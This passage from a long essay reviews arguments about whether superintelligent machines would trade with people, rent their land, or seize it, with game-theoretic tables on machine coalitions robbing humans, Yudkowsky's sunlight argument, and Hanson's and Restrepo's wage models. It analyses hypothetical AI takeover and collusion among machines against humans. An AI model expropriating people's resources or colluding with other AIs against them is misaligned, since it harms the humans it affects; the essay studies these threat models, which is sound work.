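6. Steps 4 and 5 don't depend on empathy or other human traits.
7. Machines that care nothing for people would therefore still tend to keep the law, even toward people with no power, as long as enough powerful machines upheld it.

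The first step rules out the single dominant superintelligence that den Otter expected. Grace treated this step as a matter of degree, since three agents with half of the world's power could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. The sixth step is hard to test, because every society so far has consisted of humans. For evidence, she looked at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought the law usually protected them to some extent, though she hadn't studied this in depth.

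The fourth step may also depend on human limits. Machines might plot faster than people can, or inspect one another's code to check that none would inform on the others. The law's defenders could use the same abilities to catch them, so it's unclear which side would benefit.

### Four groups of machines

The fifth step generalizes Hanson's point about blond people. Guive Assadi uses it in *The case for AI property rights*, which argues for giving AIs legal rights. He says that the fear of being next makes expropriation unattractive even when it would be easy. How well this fear protects people depends on which machines have it and how strong they are.

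Suppose four groups of machines own 100 units of property between them, in proportion to their strength. People own 5 units and have no strength. Any set of groups with more than half of the total strength can rob anyone, and its members share what they take in proportion to strength. Each seizure has a fixed chance of leading to another, in which the remaining groups rob the weakest among them.

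| Machine group | Strength and property | Gain from robbing people | Objects if the chance of another seizure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | never objects |
| B | 30 | 1.5 | about 51% |
| C | 20 | 1 | about 26% |
| D | 10 | 0.5 | about 5% |

Group D gains half a unit and then has 10.5 units to lose, so a chance of about 5 percent of losing them is enough to deter it. C can tolerate more risk because it would share in robbing D before being robbed itself. B would share in two further robberies before facing A alone, and A would never be robbed.

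C and D together have only 30 percent of the strength, so A and B can ignore their objections. People are safe only if B objects too, and B objects only if the chance that each seizure will lead to another is above 50 percent. If people had more property, the machines would accept more risk to get it. If people owned 100 units instead of 5, D wouldn't object until the chance reached 50 percent, and B wouldn't until it reached about 83 percent. The fear of precedent would therefore protect people least while they still owned much of the world, though they might also have some strength of their own then.

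Machines that look ahead might not expect the risk to be the same at every step. Once D is gone, any two of the remaining groups could rob the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because it would then be left alone with the stronger. A, B and C can work this out in advance. Together they have 90 percent of the strength, so they can rob people and D without fearing that they will be next. Machines have the most reason to fear a precedent when they can't tell where the seizures will stop, for example because each group's strength may change from year to year.

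D's risk also depends on what precedent the machines take from the first seizure. If they conclude that the strong may rob the weak, D has good reason to worry. But if they conclude only that machines may rob humans, the precedent doesn't threaten any machine. The chance of another seizure could then fall below 5 percent, in which case even D would join in.

Grace worried about this kind of dividing line, which she called a Schelling point, meaning an obvious choice that people can settle on without discussing it. If everyone expects the machines to side with one another against humans, plotters hardly need to recruit anyone, and because the boundary is clear, they can also trust that the robbery will stop there. She thought people would be safer among a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures, with no obvious place to draw the line. She also thought it would be terrible to give the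 two groups separate legal systems.

In Hanson's 1994 scenario, uploads would help blur the line between humans and machines because they have human minds in artificial bodies. AIs not copied from brains would leave fewer cases in between. Even under a shared legal system, the same law could affect humans and machines differently. A reader of Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal. Removing it would suffocate living things but not the AIs.

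Hanson's other reason, that short people have tall friends, can work even where the line is clear. Suppose the machines see no risk of further seizures, but B and C do business with people and would lose it by robbing them. A and D together have exactly half of the strength, so they need B or C to join them. C could get at most about 1.7 of the 5 units, whichever groups took part, so it would refuse if it had more business than that to lose. Without C, B could get at most about 2.1 units, by joining A alone, so it would refuse if it had more than that to lose. Just under 4 units of business, divided between B and C in this way, would protect 5 units of property. But people would need something to sell, and Hanson had turned to law partly because he expected that they might have nothing to sell.

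## The reply that taking can pay better than trading

People with nothing to sell would still own land, buildings and the matter in their own bodies. Some members of the list thought a superintelligence would want these far more than anything people could make, and that nothing would oblige it to pay for them.

### Spare atoms

Assange supported his remark about "spare atoms" with an argument that Sandberg quoted in his reply. Assange wrote that superintelligences wanting to control the material that superintelligences run on will multiply, and the others "will become food". He thought it took religious faith to expect anything better for humanity. By this argument, humans would be in danger even if most superintelligences weren't hostile, because a few that seized material would outgrow the ones that held back.

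Rob Harris answered on 17 August that people who enhanced themselves would have to choose their own motives, and that few humans would choose the ones Assange described. But he expected the original human influence to weaken each time an enhanced mind chose its motives again. This supports Assange's argument, because the minds that happened to choose expansion would control more and more of the material.

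Eugene Leitl had made a related point two weeks earlier. A member named Paul asked why a superintelligence would give up the diversity and unique information in people just to get more computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Leitl replied that the atoms of a human body could produce much more diversity, much faster, if rearranged. His objection is harder to answer than Assange's because he grants that the machine values what people offer. Even so, the machine would leave a person alone only if it had no better use for her atoms.

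Bradbury accepted the point about atoms but doubted that a rational mind would bother. He estimated that taking apart one planet to build solar collectors would multiply the available energy about ten trillion times, and that nanotechnology would multiply computing density another hundred million times. Taking apart most of the other planets might only triple or quadruple the result. After gains like these, rearranging people's atoms would hardly be worth the trouble. He thought a more likely reason to remove Earth was that it blocked the lasers connecting two computers. Sending the beams around it would take so little effort that nostalgia for the planet would probably save it, though he couldn't promise that.

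Bradbury's case is strongest for the atoms in people's bodies, which together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The land and sunlight that feed those bodies are worth more. His case also relies on the machine having some attachment to Earth, because a mind that doesn't care about people at all would have reason to take even a small gain.

### Yudkowsky's two sentences

Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbert on 25 August 1999 made two objections, each in one sentence. He first pointed out that chimpanzees, "much less rocks", are not known for moving into janitorial jobs. In this case the weaker party is no use as a trading partner. He then made the objection that weak producers hold resources that stronger ones could use better, which applies even if the weaker party would make a good trading partner.

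Bradbury answered both objections the same day. He said that comparative advantage requires both sides to be able to do the job, which would exclude the chimpanzees. This isn't quite right, since trade often helps most when one side can't make a thing at all, as when a cold country buys bananas. He answered the second objection by saying that seizing resources uses up resources too. A superintelligence would let a distant producer go on doing an extraordinarily poor job if fetching a tenth of its raw materials took a hundred years of a star's output. But people would live on the same planet as the first machines, so distance would not protect them.

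Yudkowsky also rejected Crocker's hope that people could support themselves as entertainers. He replied that even he could design far more entertaining creatures using the same atoms, so by Crocker's reasoning the machines would replace people with Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The same objection applies to any kind of trade. A machine that gains by trading with people might gain more by replacing them with a better trading partner. Humans do something similar when they clear a forest to build houses.

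Yudkowsky thought it was up to superintelligences whether to replace people or upload them, since they would know more than he did. He was confident that they would choose well, but less sure that people would survive the choice. He had told den Otter on 1 August that he would move against AIs if he thought they would cause harm. He was trying to speed up AI because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology to come first otherwise.

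That December Yudkowsky argued that people might get very good terms from an AI. Greg Burch had said that an AI able to replace a human would be human for all practical purposes and wouldn't work for free. Yudkowsky replied that people insist on payment because evolution selected against those who let others exploit them. An AI would have "no particular reason to demand a fair trade". If it needed an hour of human time or a gram of material, it might give a million hours of its own work in return.

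An AI with no evolved instincts would treat people however its goals required. If time was its most plentiful resource, it could be generous with its time. But it might be short of the gram, and then it would have a reason to take the gram without offering anything in return.

### Take, rent or trade

The two sides in 1999 mostly compared seizing people's resources with buying what people make. They said little about a third possibility, that a machine could buy the resources.

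In the earlier example, the AI could make 100 designs or 50 meals in an hour, and the person could make 1 design or 2 meals. Suppose she grows her food on a plot of land, and the AI now has customers for as many meals as it can get. With the AI's machinery on it, the plot would yield 20 meals an hour after running costs. If the AI made those meals any other way, it would make 40 fewer designs. The person needs the plot to produce meals but not to make designs.

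| What the AI does | AI's gain per hour | What the person gets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 1 design |
| Buys her 2 meals for 2 designs | 2 designs | 2 designs |
| Rents her plot for 5 designs | 35 designs | 6 designs |
| Seizes her plot | 40 designs, minus the cost of seizure | 1 design at most |

If the AI could only buy meals or seize the plot, it would seize the plot unless that meant giving up more than 38 designs an hour. If it can also rent the plot for 5 designs an hour, it gains from seizing it only if that means giving up fewer than 5. Renting therefore makes the plot much easier to protect. It also gives the person 5 designs in rent and leaves her free to make 1 herself.

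Comparative advantage doesn't affect the choice between renting and seizing. Suppose the person could make only half a meal an hour. She would then give up 2 designs per meal, as the AI does, and neither would gain from trading meals. The AI would still gain 35 designs by renting her plot, or 40 minus whatever it lost in seizing it. Yudkowsky was right that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't protect resources the AI could use better. But an AI that can use the plot that much better would still gain plenty after paying rent, so his objection doesn't show that it would seize the plot, which depends on how much it would lose by doing so.

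Assange's argument about selection also depends on the cost of seizure, because machines that seize land will outgrow machines that rent it only if seizing it costs less than the rent.

The cost of seizure also limits the rent the person can charge. If seizure were impossible, any rent between 1 and 38 designs an hour would leave both sides better off than trading meals. If seizure cost 3 designs, the AI wouldn't pay more than 3. If it cost a tenth of a design, she might accept a tenth, since otherwise she would lose the plot and get nothing. She could lose nearly all the value of her land this way without the AI ever seizing it. A reader of Simon Lermen's essay *Comparative advantage and AI* (2025) described the extreme case, in which the stronger side offers a painless death in return for not fighting back.

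Rent continues for as long as the lease does, while much of the spending on a seizure may come at the start. Another reader of Lermen's essay applied this to humanity as a whole, saying that a superintelligence would spend resources once to kill people and then have their space and energy essentially forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a permanent rent of 5 designs an hour is worth 20 years' rent today, or 876,000 designs. The AI makes that many in a year, so it would spend up to a year's output on a seizure that ended the rent. At 1 percent, it would spend up to five years' output. A more patient AI would find seizure more attractive if all the spending came at once, but less attractive if other machines would refuse to deal with a thief ever again.

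### Copies, and a quarrel over a web tool

Lermen was responding to a web tool by Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind on policy for the most advanced AI. The tool divides tasks between 10 humans and 10 AIs, and gives the humans useful work even when the AIs are better at everything. Lermen thinks this leaves out companies' ability to run as many AIs as they have hardware for. He also noticed that the tool assigned people to make artisan furniture and provide therapy to other people, neither of which an AI would want.

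Copying undercuts the cook, as the second machine did in the earlier example. But copies need chips, electricity and space, so her plot becomes more valuable as their numbers grow. She might then charge more rent, which would give the AI more reason to avoid paying it. Lermen added that machines could keep buying land and other crucial resources until people had none left. That would break no property rule, but people would have to agree to sell.

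Charles Dillon wrote in *On comparative advantage and AGI* (2025) that the tool did what it was meant to do, and that Lermen was attacking a position nobody held. Lermen said he had seen people argue that comparative advantage means everything will be fine, but acknowledged that Krier had told him it wouldn't be enough by itself. One reader thought Lermen and Krier were discussing different kinds of AI, because Krier had written about AI of roughly human ability. Lermen answered that the tool also had a section on superintelligence. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) separately objects that the theory doesn't predict how much people would earn or how many jobs would be left.

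### An AI that might lose

An AI deciding whether to seize resources has to allow for the chance of failure, which Stuart Armstrong considered in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the essay about hamburgers and cat videos. In his example, the person can make 100 videos a day, and the universe will last only one day. The AI could make 50,000 videos with her energy. Armstrong concluded that it would try to take the energy even if its chance of success were only one in 50,000.

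He left out the trade that the AI would give up by taking her energy. Buying the 100 videos from her saves the AI 10 joules on each, enough to make 50 more videos of its own. Trying to take her energy is therefore worthwhile only if the AI has at least one chance in a thousand of succeeding, and it needs a higher chance if people can punish a failed attempt. Armstrong was right that a more efficient AI would accept a lower chance of success. If it became ten times as efficient at both tasks, it could make 500,000 videos with her energy, but trading on the same terms would still gain it only 50. One chance in ten thousand would then be enough.

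Renting makes a far bigger difference. Suppose the person sells the AI all the energy she would have used that day for the price of 1,000 videos. The AI can then make 50,000 and is 49,000 ahead. If a failed attempt to seize the energy would leave it with nothing, seizing is the better choice only when the chance of success is above 98 percent. But if the AI could go back to renting on the same terms after failing, even a small chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. Renting therefore gives people this protection only if an AI that tries to rob them can no longer trade with them.

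Armstrong's essay similarly concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but gives no extra security to people who don't. He also explained why strong countries don't invade weak ones more often. A country is rarely better than its neighbor at everything, and most of what it could capture is people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over and easy to damage. Its leaders would also have to persuade their own public to support an invasion. Much of this would not restrain an AI that wanted land and energy, since land survives a war better than a factory does.

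### Partners who are slow or can't talk

A superintelligence might find people too slow to deal with. Bradbury noted that in 1999 people paid about $10 to get a parcel a day sooner. A superintelligence waiting for an answer from another star would lose years of very fast computing. He asked whether Spain would have paid for Columbus's voyages if bringing back the spices had taken as long as 142 trips around the world. Even a person next door could be too slow for a mind that thought a million times faster, because it would experience her ten-second reply as a wait of nearly four months.

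The AI wouldn't have to give the wait its full attention, though. In his December post, Yudkowsky imagined AIs leaving most jobs to simple subroutines that called on the main mind for a few seconds an hour. A subroutine like that could deal with people. The delay is also a stronger objection to hiring people than to renting from them, because someone has to order the meals every hour, while a ten-year lease on the plot takes one negotiation.

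A common way to dismiss trade between humans and superintelligences is to say that people don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) asked why they don't, given how much useful work ants could do. She worked out roughly what a colony might charge to clean a small cafeteria:

1. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. In sugar, that costs about $3.
2. They might want more than the bare minimum, so Grace guessed $5.
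3. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it takes three weeks over an animal weighing 1.5 kilograms, it moves about 70 grams a day.
4. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.
5. The colony could therefore do the job for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

Ants would do even better at jobs that people find hard, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. Nobody can get this work by force, since killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

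Grace thought trade with ants fails because people can't tell ants what they want, and an ant may not have the memory or stable identity to keep an agreement for five minutes. If ants could understand even one offer, such as honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Her explanation also fits Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example better than Bradbury's explanation did. A chimpanzee could push a broom, but people can't negotiate hours and pay with it. AIs can talk to people, so this particular obstacle would not arise.

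She conceded that ants can do many things people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to people. In the comments under his own essay, Lermen objected to hers that ants were too limited to follow new orders even if they had a language. He added that people can't build reliable robots as small as ants, whereas a superintelligence could build workers better than humans. His first objection is the less serious one, because ants would need little understanding to accept the offer of honey.

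One of Lermen's readers made Grace's point using mosquitoes as an example. People could supply them with stored animal blood if they agreed to stop biting, and this would probably cost less than wiping them out. The reader thought there was no such deal because people can't coordinate with mosquitoes, and that the difference in power had little to do with it. When someone objected that humans may soon be able to kill every mosquito, the reader replied that technology might make the blood cheaper too. The better option depends on which is cheaper at the time. The same is true of the choice between renting and seizing, except that people would be paying the mosquitoes to stop harming them.

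None of this helps an ant whose nest is on a building site. The builder has no use for the ant's labor, and "some dirt" is what the builder needs. Ants that could talk might ask to move first, and the builder could often allow this with little trouble. But the ants could charge rent only if someone treated the nest as theirs.

### Horses and conquered land

Engines replaced horses even though horses understood people well enough to work for them. Vladimir, a commenter at Econlib (2010), asked why most horses had not benefited from comparative advantage. He thought the mathematics of trade was valid but hid many questionable assumptions. The economist Tyler Cowen asked his readers a similar question in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). He quoted an account of how, after tractors and other engines spread, owners sent many draft horses to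 slaughter and several breeds declined sharply.

The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark. He says there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

The low wage explains why breeding horses stopped being profitable, but not why their owners could sell them for meat. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses, because they didn't own themselves and couldn't refuse to trade. The essay imagines an evil double of Ricardo, whose model has the dictator of England conquer Portugal. The dictator would still give each country the work it does comparatively best, but Portugal would get only what he chose to leave it. A country that refuses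 to trade goes back to supplying itself in Ricardo's model, but dies in his double's.

Horses are therefore good evidence against relying on trade without property rights, but weak evidence against Hanson's argument, because he assumed that people would keep their property rights. A horse that owned a meadow could have lived on the grass or the rent. *AGI will not make labor worthless* lists further differences between horses and people. Engines could replace horses completely, while AIs and people are not perfect substitutes. People can also use new technology to become more productive, and can own the AIs. The last difference holds only as long as the AIs, or whoever controls them, respect the owners' claims.

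Some readers of the essay on horses thought that talk of glue factories exaggerated how violent the horses' decline was. One suggested that horses' long service had influenced human values, so that people now enjoy riding them and still keep them out of affection.

The American colonies are a closer comparison, because Native Americans could trade and make treaties. Lermen wrote that colonists had not traded much with them. A reader called this "wildly mistaken", citing the fur and deerskin trades, the use of Native American shell beads as legal currency in Massachusetts for a time, and large purchases of land. Lermen answered that the trade was small compared with the theft. Even if he underestimated the trade, the reader's examples show colonists buying from people whose land other colonists took, so a long history of trade didn't determine whether colonists would next buy or take.

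Twenty-five years after his post about chimpanzees, Yudkowsky used the same case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), pointing out that the labor of Native Americans wasn't necessarily more profitable to Europeans than their land. He said Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europe could grow richer by trading peacefully and leaving them the land. The essay on horses corrects him, because the law does imply that trading would make Europe richer than leaving the other continent alone. But the law doesn't settle whether conquest would make Europe richer still, and the balance of strength that makes trade the better choice may not last.

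### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote the 2024 essay against people who say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagined superintelligences surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that share of the energy they could collect. The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to every stranger who asks, even though he would barely miss it.

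Yudkowsky compares trying to buy the sunlight instead to trying to sell Arnault a single cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth more than that to Arnault, he would refuse if he could get one for less elsewhere. To buy $77 of sunlight, people would have to use it to make something that superintelligences valued more than anything the superintelligences could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this.

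This is harder to answer than the case of the plot, because nobody has to invade Earth to take its sunlight. A complete shell around the Sun would block that light automatically, and the superintelligences would have to give up some sunlight to leave a gap. Taking it would hurt them only if somebody could punish them for closing the gap.

People could rent out most of their sunlight and survive, but not all of it. By Yudkowsky's figures, human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. If growing food under lamps wasted 99 percent of the energy, people would still need only about a two-thousandth of the sunlight to feed themselves. They could offer the rest to the superintelligences instead of having to make something worth $77. But they would have to own the sunlight to sell it, and owning a field wouldn't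 give them a claim to light a million kilometers above it, so superintelligences could block all the sunlight reaching Earth without violating anyone's land title.

Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to superintelligences that don't care about people. A reader of the version posted as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted that conclusion but questioned whether superintelligences would care so little. Very slight concern could be enough, because a superintelligence that spent a billionth of its income on what people want could leave the gap for Earth's sunlight and still have more than half of that billionth left. Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a small share of its resources, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably use machine learning to make one want that.

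## Peaceful trade and wages that fall below the cost of living

Even if machines never take anything from anyone, people may be unable to live on what they earn. Hanson, who relied on law more than anyone else in the debate, expected this. In his scenarios, machines sign contracts, repay their loans and leave human property alone, but human wages still collapse because machines will do the same work for less.

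### Copies at the edge of poverty

In his 1990 post, Hanson divided the future into three ages. In the first, nanotechnology makes wealth grow much faster than population, and nearly everyone with reasonable investments lives better than before. In the second, people can upload and copy themselves cheaply, so population can outgrow wealth. In the third, AI programs compete with human minds, and Hanson found it very hard to say what would follow.

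He expected most copies in the second age to be poor. Most of a poor copy's capital would be the hardware that ran it. Bankruptcy would mean losing that hardware and dying, so the copy would accept harsh and alien work to avoid it. Many copies would die anyway. A copy in trouble could sell its fast brain and move to a slower, cheaper one, but a mind used to one speed might compete badly at another and keep falling behind.

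Hanson thought people with money would still make copies of themselves, because copies would be the best investment. He argued that a thousand or a million minds with half a billion simple digging machines would mine an asteroid better than one mind with a billion. People who refused to copy themselves could "live like kings", but their part of the economy would shrink. Hanson said that people who, like him, wanted to influence the long-term future might choose to make many copies even though most would be poor.

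In his 1994 article, Hanson explained how pay would fall. He imagined that someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, so the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If legal work pays well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt for its own brain and body. An upload who reasons this way will keep making copies until pay falls to her minimum.

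Suppose three lawyers upload themselves when legal work pays $100,000 a year. The first won't make copies that would earn less than $60,000, the second sets the limit at $20,000, and the third at $1,000. All three copy themselves until pay falls to $60,000. The second and third continue to $20,000, and the third continues alone to $1,000. By then there are far more lawyers, and nearly all of them are copies of the third. The other two, and every human lawyer, have had to find other work. Hanson thought that even a few uploads like the third would be enough to push wages this low, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep pay up.

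He expected the same in trades that no upload had learned, since lenders could finance a copy's training. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he guessed that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

Copying would stop when no capable upload found life worth living at the going wage. If some always did, it would stop when a lower standard of living would make copies too unproductive to afford even that standard. Hanson didn't expect the first limit to hold for long, because each round of copying would favor people who accepted less, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. He expected spending on anything that didn't raise productivity to disappear, but he didn't think uploads would end up as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves just to increase their numbers would lose out to those who copied only when it was profitable.

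Twelve years later, Hanson defended the article in an e-mail exchange with Hughes, the sociologist who had criticized the extropians' politics. The exchange was published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). In it, Hanson suggested that unregulated upload wages could be as low as $1 a year. He also corrected Hughes on why people would lose their jobs, saying his main argument was that uploads would cost much less than people, whether or not they were more capable. Wages could therefore collapse without superintelligence.

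### How machines first raise wages and then set them

Hanson put the argument into mathematics in 1998, this time for machine intelligence of any kind. His simplest model has one equation for production:

Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ

Y is the economy's output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α, the exponent on labor, is .25, 1 percent more labor raises output by about a quarter of 1 percent. Because the inputs are multiplied together, more computers make an hour of labor worth more.

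Labor is the sum L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace people. One more machine worker therefore adds as much labor as one more human worker.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which in this model is αY/L. At first, machines that could replace people cost too much for anyone to buy, so U, the quantity of these machines in use, is zero. With α at .25, the wage is then a quarter of output per worker. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output and therefore wages.

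The second phase begins when someone can make money by buying a machine to do a person's job. Suppose such a machine costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. After one year the machine is worth about $71,000, so it has cost its owner $29,000 in lost value and $5,000 in interest. If workers earn more than $34,000, buying machines is profitable, and investors will keep buying them until wages fall to that level. Two years later the same machine costs $50,000, and the wage is $17,000. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, however much the economy produces, unless interest rates rise very rapidly.

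Hanson chose values he considered conservative, setting α at .25, β at .5 and γ at .02. He assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In his model, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence, doubling in 16 years, and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling in 18 months.

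Growth speeds up because labor no longer depends on the human population. Investors can add workers as easily as computers, which in effect raises the exponent on computers from .02 to .27. Falling computer prices directly add about 9.4 percentage points to annual growth, up from 0.7. Reinvestment multiplies the direct sources of growth by about four, up from about two, because a larger share of the economy's inputs can grow with output.

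These results are sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised them by a fifth and slowed the growth of technology to keep the first phase about the same, output in the second phase doubled in less than six months. In another version, where technology improves as the economy gains experience, cutting the exponent on human labor from .25 to .241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at .24 growth accelerates without limit. Hanson also cited his own projection, based on the history of economic growth, that the economy would switch to doubling every one or two years around 2025. He warned that this date was very uncertain, and the switch hasn't happened.

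People's wages could recover if the owners of capital wanted some services only from other people, for example because having a human servant gave them status. If these services kept labor's exponent at .05, output would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it. If the exponent dropped suddenly from .25 to .05, wages would fall by 80 percent and take between five and six years to recover. The owners would have to keep spending the same proportion of their fast-growing income on human service.

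In his second model, Hanson drops the assumption that machines become able to do every job at once. He ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. People do the jobs where their advantage is greatest and computers do the rest, following the law of comparative advantage. At the boundary, a person who can do the work of three computers earns three times as much as one computer.

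As computers take over more jobs, people move to jobs where their advantage over computers is larger. This supports wages, but falling computer prices push wages down. In Hanson's example, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. The human advantage at the boundary between human and computer jobs triples in that time, but computer prices fall to a quarter of their earlier level, so wages end up a quarter lower even though output per person more than doubles. Wages could keep rising if there were no limit to how much better people can be at any job, but if there is a limit, they eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

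### From wages to income from capital

In Hanson's 1998 model, people who keep a constant fraction of all capital earn income from it that grows with the economy, even as their wages fall.

Suppose a woman earns eight times her cost of living when machines begin to set her wage. She also owns capital, and she reinvests enough of the income from it to keep her share of the world's capital constant. She spends the rest, which at first equals a tenth of her cost of living. Her wage halves every two years, and her spending from capital doubles every 18 months. The table gives both as multiples of her cost of living.

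| Year | Wage | Spending from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 |

After six years her wage barely covers her cost of living, but her spending from capital has grown sixteenfold. After ten years she is richer than when she started, and almost all of her income comes from capital. Had she started with a tenth as much capital, she would have fallen slightly short of her cost of living for a little over two years around year eight, and could have covered the difference with savings. A worker with no capital or savings could not live on her wage after year six.

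The table assumes that her cost of living stays the same. If machines bid up the price of land and energy, food and housing will cost more, and her wage will fall below her cost of living sooner.

### Why a gain from trade may not be a living

None of this contradicts the theory of comparative advantage, which implies only that trade won't leave the cook worse off than working alone. She can be sure of that option only if she owns her kitchen.

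Suppose she instead rents the kitchen for 1 design an hour and sells the AI 2 meals an hour for 2 designs each, the highest price it will accept. That leaves her 3 designs an hour, just enough to live on. But the kitchen's electricity and floor space would let the AI make 10 more designs an hour, so it can offer the landlord far more than the 4 designs she takes in. She loses the kitchen and can no longer cook for the AI or work for herself. If she had owned the kitchen, she could have stopped cooking and lived on the rent.

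Everyone has traded voluntarily, nobody has cheated or robbed the worker, and she still has a comparative advantage over the AI in making meals. But the gains from trade predicted by the theory are little help to someone who owns only her ability to work. According to Hanson's 1994 article, most wealth consists of people's ability to work.

Hanson's 1998 paper also makes Hibbert's suspicion that long-run competition would eliminate the weakest producers more precise. Wages can fall below what a human needs to live if machines can run for less. People would then be in the position of Britain's horses, which could still have found work, but at a wage that wouldn't feed them.

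### What recent models add

Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises the AI company Anthropic, studied an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defined AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. He agrees with Hanson that the cost of a machine replacement limits a worker's pay. If a machine would need 5 units of computing power to do a person's work, nobody will pay her more than those 5 units are worth.

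Restrepo separates work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. Machines eventually take on every type of essential work, though people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, but only because their pay is too low to make automating it worthwhile.

Restrepo also agrees with Hanson that labor's share of income falls toward zero. Suppose all workers together can do the work of 10 units of computing power, and machines supply another 90. Workers then earn at most a tenth of all income. When machines supply 990 units, workers earn at most a hundredth, even if each of them earns as much as before. Restrepo cites estimates that computing power could eventually grow until all human brains together make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of it.

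Restrepo considers whether Ricardo's theory would lead people and AIs to specialize in different kinds of essential work. If they did, the AIs' output would keep growing while the people's stayed fixed, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. Machines must therefore do all the essential jobs, including those that people also do. He points out that Ricardo's theory never required complete specialization. A very large country makes both goods, and its own costs then set the price. Similarly, an AI that wants more meals than the cook can supply will cook some itself and pay her 2 designs for each meal she cooks. That is the highest price Ricardo's theory allows, yet she still can't earn more as the AI grows richer.

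Restrepo is more hopeful than Hanson about wages, arguing that total wages would never fall below their pre-AGI level. Suppose a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they did before AGI. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so moving them can't raise the total. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to the AGI economy as they could produce in the zone, and their wages must have been at least that high.

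The zone plays the same role as the cook's kitchen. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if workers in the zone need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise. That would protect landowners, but tenants could lose.

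The two models predict different wages because they assume different returns to scale. In Restrepo's model, doubling the number of workers and the amount of computing power doubles output. Each unit of computing power therefore keeps its value, and so does the work that it could replace. Hanson's exponents add up to only .77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent, as if a fixed resource such as land were limiting production. Each machine then earns less as the number of machines grows, and human wages fall with machine earnings. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise concluded that full automation would lower labor's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

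Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, described the same issue historically in a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*. He said that land was the bottleneck for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labor the bottleneck instead. If machines make labor reproducible, it will stop being one.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) called the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo's paper. They thought materials such as rare earth minerals might remain scarce. They also pointed out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers already live with partial automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

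Their figures also bear on Hanson's assumption that computer prices halve every two years. The annual improvement in what a dollar buys in microprocessors slowed from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. If wages followed prices at the slower rate, they would take about 25 years, instead of six, to fall from eight times the cost of living to subsistence. But machine work can become cheaper quickly even when chip prices fall slowly, because algorithms also improve. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms for training language models had the same effect as 22,000 times more computing power, which is equivalent to doubling computing power about every seven or eight months.

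Wages may also fall in sudden steps. If computing power is what limits automation, Restrepo expects pay to adjust gradually, as in Hanson's models. But if computing power is already plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, pay drops abruptly when machines become able to do the last of a worker's tasks.

### When the fall begins, and for whom

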